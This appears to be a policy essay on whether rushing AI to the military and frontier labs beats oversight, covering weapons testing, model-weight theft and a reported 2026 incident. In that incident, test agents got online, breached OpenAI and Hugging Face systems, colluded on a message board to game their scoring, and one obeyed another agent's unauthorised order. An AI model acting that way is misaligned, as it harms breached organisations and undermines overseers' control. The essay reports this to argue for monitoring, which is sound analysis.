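Armed forces, intelligence agencies and network defenders all want new models quickly. The fourth premise of the argument from rivalry is that getting models to them sooner adds more to security than oversight would. Speed and oversight protect against different dangers, so whether the premise is true depends on how large each danger is.

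### What speed buys

The first intelligence agency to have a model that can find a certain kind of software flaw can repair its own government's systems and break into other countries' until rivals have similar models. New weapons give a similar temporary advantage. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Each side keeps changing its drones to get past the other's defences. A country that moves early can also influence standards, because allies who buy its systems tend to adopt its methods. A country that falls far behind may have to give in to a stronger rival's threats without a war.

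Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made speed official policy in a January 2026 memo for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He expected the military AI race to last for years and argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth argues that commercial models improve so fast that soldiers will always work with old ones if the military takes a year to approve each model. He therefore wants the newest models in service within 30 days of public release. He also expects the side that learns fastest to win, and thinks soldiers learn by using a system, reporting problems within days and getting a better version. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he called obstacles such as testing "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic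 inconveniences". For example, soldiers can die if their base has to wait six months for approval of a defence against drones.

That last point is right, and the Pentagon has applied it sensibly to anti-drone weapons. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must count delay as a risk and reuse relevant test data. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same weapon for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves time without reducing what is known about the weapon.

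The January memo goes much further. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. He compares two risks without estimating either, and which is greater depends on the system. A model that drafts supply orders does little harm when it makes a mistake, but one that recommends targets can get the wrong people killed. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the military adopts AI instead of how well it works. This is mostly fair, although Hegseth also asked for measures of AI's effect on missions.

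The memo is also about the Pentagon's own approvals, so it gives no reason to exempt OpenAI or Anthropic from audits. A military that adopts a model within 30 days of its release has little time to test it, so it has to rely more on the developer's tests.

### What weapons testing is for

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, dates from 2012 and covers weapons that can select and attack targets on their own once someone activates them. The Federation of American Scientists quotes its aim of reducing failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on the wrong people or things. The causes it lists include coding errors, human mistakes, poor communications and enemy hacking.

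The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires realistic tests. A weapon has to work as intended, stay within a set area, let people stop it and resist enemy manipulation. Senior officials must also review some weapons before development and again before use. That review doesn't seem to have slowed the military much. Soon after the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense reported that no weapon was known to have needed it. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

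CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast. But Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire. He added that the United States could lose the use of bases on an ally's territory after an accident there, which gives enemies a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing one.

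The Patriot air-defence system had accidents of this kind during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet on its way back to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the computer's criteria were too broad because they were based on missiles of this type from all over the world. The Tornado's identification signal had probably also failed. On April 2 Patriot missiles killed an American pilot in a Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. Between these two accidents, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting him.

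In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's performance. The board judged the system a success against Iraqi missiles, but found that it worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.

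Tests can also miss rare faults. The board noted that about 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 flights had created millions of chances for a mistake. Suppose the system mistakes a friendly plane for a threat once in a million encounters. Three million encounters would produce about three mistakes, but a test of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of producing even one. Testers would need about three million encounters without a mistake to be 95% sure the rate was below one in a million. Nobody can fly that many tests, so testers have to use simulations and choose the situations most likely to confuse the system, such as a friendly jet descending towards a battery that has lost contact with its headquarters.

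The Patriot stopped missiles, and the Army was right to use it even though it killed three allied airmen after years of testing. A defender of speed can cite this record against oversight, but the Patriot failed at a task in which exercises had already revealed a problem, and nobody had fixed it. Less testing would have made such failures more likely.

### Whether an untested system is an advantage

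Whether an untested weapon gives an army an advantage depends on what happens when it fails. A cheap attack drone that crashes harmlessly half the time can still be worth using, because each failure destroys only a drone. Hegseth's method of learning in the field works well for weapons like this. But an air-defence battery that fails may shoot down its own side's planes. Pilots then have to avoid it, and commanders may switch it off, so an army can get little use out of an advanced system.

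Keeping a person in charge doesn't remove the need for tests. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine anticipates AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and warns that faster wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon told reporters that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. But people were also monitoring the Patriots. They had a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the computer, and they didn't prevent the mistakes.

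The office that checks weapons tests has meanwhile shrunk. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because the armed services, which want their new weapons to succeed, were judging their own tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 and ended its use of contractors. He said this would remove duplicate work and save $300 million a year. Federal law still requires realistic testing before full production of major weapons, and Hegseth's board can't waive that. But the office now has fewer people to judge whether the tests were good enough, just as weapons with AI are becoming harder to test. No public evidence yet links an accident to the cuts.

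On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the office preparing for the command will try out a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority to run its own operational tests. The testers would be closer to the soldiers who use the weapons, but they would work for a command whose purpose is to field robots.

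The Pentagon has also tried to remove limits that developers set themselves. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic in early 2026. The company had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The episode shows that a large customer can put heavy pressure on a company's voluntary safeguards, which would be harder to negotiate away if the law required them.

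### A lead that fits on a hard drive

Hurrying to build the best model gains a country little if a rival then steals it. The parameters of a model as large as DeepSeek V4 take up about 1.6 terabytes and fit on one hard drive. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in less than four hours. If China stole the best American model, the American lead in models would disappear that day. The lead would return as American companies released better models, unless the stolen one helped Chinese researchers keep up.

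There is no public evidence that a foreign government has stolen a frontier model's weights, but smaller leaks have happened. Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers. In 2024 the French company Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. Both leaks apparently came from people with legitimate access. That same year, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal a developer's weights. They concluded that companies could not yet withstand attacks by the most capable states and would need government help.

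Companies already have good reasons to protect their weights. In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the computers that store its weights. At 10 megabits per second, copying 1.6 terabytes takes about 15 days, which gives the company much more time to notice a theft. But Anthropic said this security standard wasn't meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) adds less security than one might expect, because it requires large developers to describe their security in their frameworks but sets no minimum level. A company must report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so California might never learn of it if China stole a model and used it quietly for research.

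Companies don't always report break-ins voluntarily. When a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, executives told the staff but not the FBI or the public. The New York Times revealed the intrusion more than a year later. OpenAI believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government, but the FBI was better able to judge that.

Companies also have an incentive to spend less on security than the country needs, because if a theft erases the American lead, the developer loses some sales, while the country loses whatever the lead was worth to its security. If stricter security slowed a developer by two weeks a year and a theft would erase a seven-month lead, the security would have to lower the yearly chance of theft by about seven percentage points to make up for the delay. Requiring developers to report every theft of model weights confidentially to federal officials would delay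 them by far less than two weeks. A detailed security checklist would be riskier, because attackers' methods could change faster than the rules.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Oversight can also reveal faults in a model before an enemy finds them or they cause an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could hack. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and attributes most of it to a research model that the company hadn't planned to release.

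METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI found that some agents refused to take part because they considered it unethical.

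One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code but ran it after another agent, which had no authority to give permission, told it to. This matters especially for the military because one of Hegseth's projects would use AI agents in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. If military agents had the same weakness, an enemy could exploit it by slipping a false order into their network. Nobody has shown that they do, but testers now know to check for it.

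OpenAI could have found the problem sooner. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and getting onto the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. The company already had a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools.

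Other developers have had similar problems. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and Meta has since disclosed unauthorised access by its agents. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

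A company can be quite open about an incident even when the law doesn't require it. California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. A state emergency official told lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. It also gave the investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts, which Greenblatt praised as an excellent precedent.

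But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, which left out the warnings in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The public learned only from Reuters that OpenAI's agents had reportedly hijacked a German website in May. A legal duty would add most here, by requiring companies to report such incidents even when nobody is hurt and to let outsiders choose what to investigate.

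It is less clear that a law would have prevented the attack. State senator Scott Wiener thinks SB 1047, his bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered it. The bill would have required yearly outside audits. An auditor might have asked why OpenAI didn't monitor its internal tests, but a yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that began in May and led to a break-in by July. Continuous monitoring would probably have helped more, whether the company chose it or a regulator required it.

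### Disasters and the rules that follow them

Some supporters of oversight argue that light rules now can prevent much harsher ones later. The Boeing 737 MAX is a good example, partly because it also involved foreign competition. Boeing launched the plane in 2011, eight months after its European rival Airbus launched a more efficient version of the A320. American regulators left much of the safety certification to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and congressional investigators blamed both the pressure to compete with Airbus and the weak oversight. The United States grounded the plane for 20 months, and Congress tightened the certification rules. Airbus delivered more than twice as many planes as Boeing in 2019.

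But good rules don't always prevent harsher ones. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Congress still made drug laws much stricter in 1962. An AI disaster in China could likewise lead to harsh rules in the United States, even if American oversight had worked.

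The events of 2026 give this argument only modest support. After the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general opened an investigation and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown. The strictest restrictions were pauses that companies imposed on themselves, and Congress hadn't passed a frontier AI law by early December. But the attack killed nobody, and a deadly accident might bring a much stronger reaction.

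One careless AI developer can harm the public and bring harsh rules on all the others. Companies could prevent disasters without a law, and they have a reason to, because they would suffer if a disaster led to a ban. But a company's own care can't protect it from another developer's carelessness, so rules that bind every developer add protection that voluntary promises can't.

### When less oversight would be right

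We can measure some of these drawbacks and benefits in months of lead. Suppose a rule lowers two yearly risks by five percentage points each: a theft that erases a seven-month lead, and an accident that stops American development for a year. The expected gain is 0.05 × 7 + 0.05 × 12, or 0.95 months a year. These numbers are made up, and they leave out the harm an accident does to people.

| Time the rule costs each year | Effect on the expected lead |
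|---|---|
| 4.5 days | Gains about 24 days |
| One month | Roughly none |
| Three months | Loses about two months |

Less oversight would be justified if a rival were close and could progress without American work, the rule were burdensome, and the risks were small. If China were only one month behind, it would gain much less from stealing a model, and an American delay of two months could put China ahead. In the racing model, one-sided caution is also risky when the follower is close and hostile. If models also couldn't do serious damage on their own, a long safety test would give up the lead for almost no benefit.

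More oversight would be right if the lead over the rival were longer, the rival depended on copying or theft, the rule imposed little burden, or a fault could do great damage before anyone noticed it. AI that could automate its own research would strengthen the case both for and against oversight, because each month of lead would be worth more, but a stolen model or an undetected fault would also do more harm.

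The effect of oversight on national security can also differ from rule to rule. For example, the Pentagon can stop repeating safety reviews of the same anti-drone weapon while Congress requires developers to report every theft of their models' weights.
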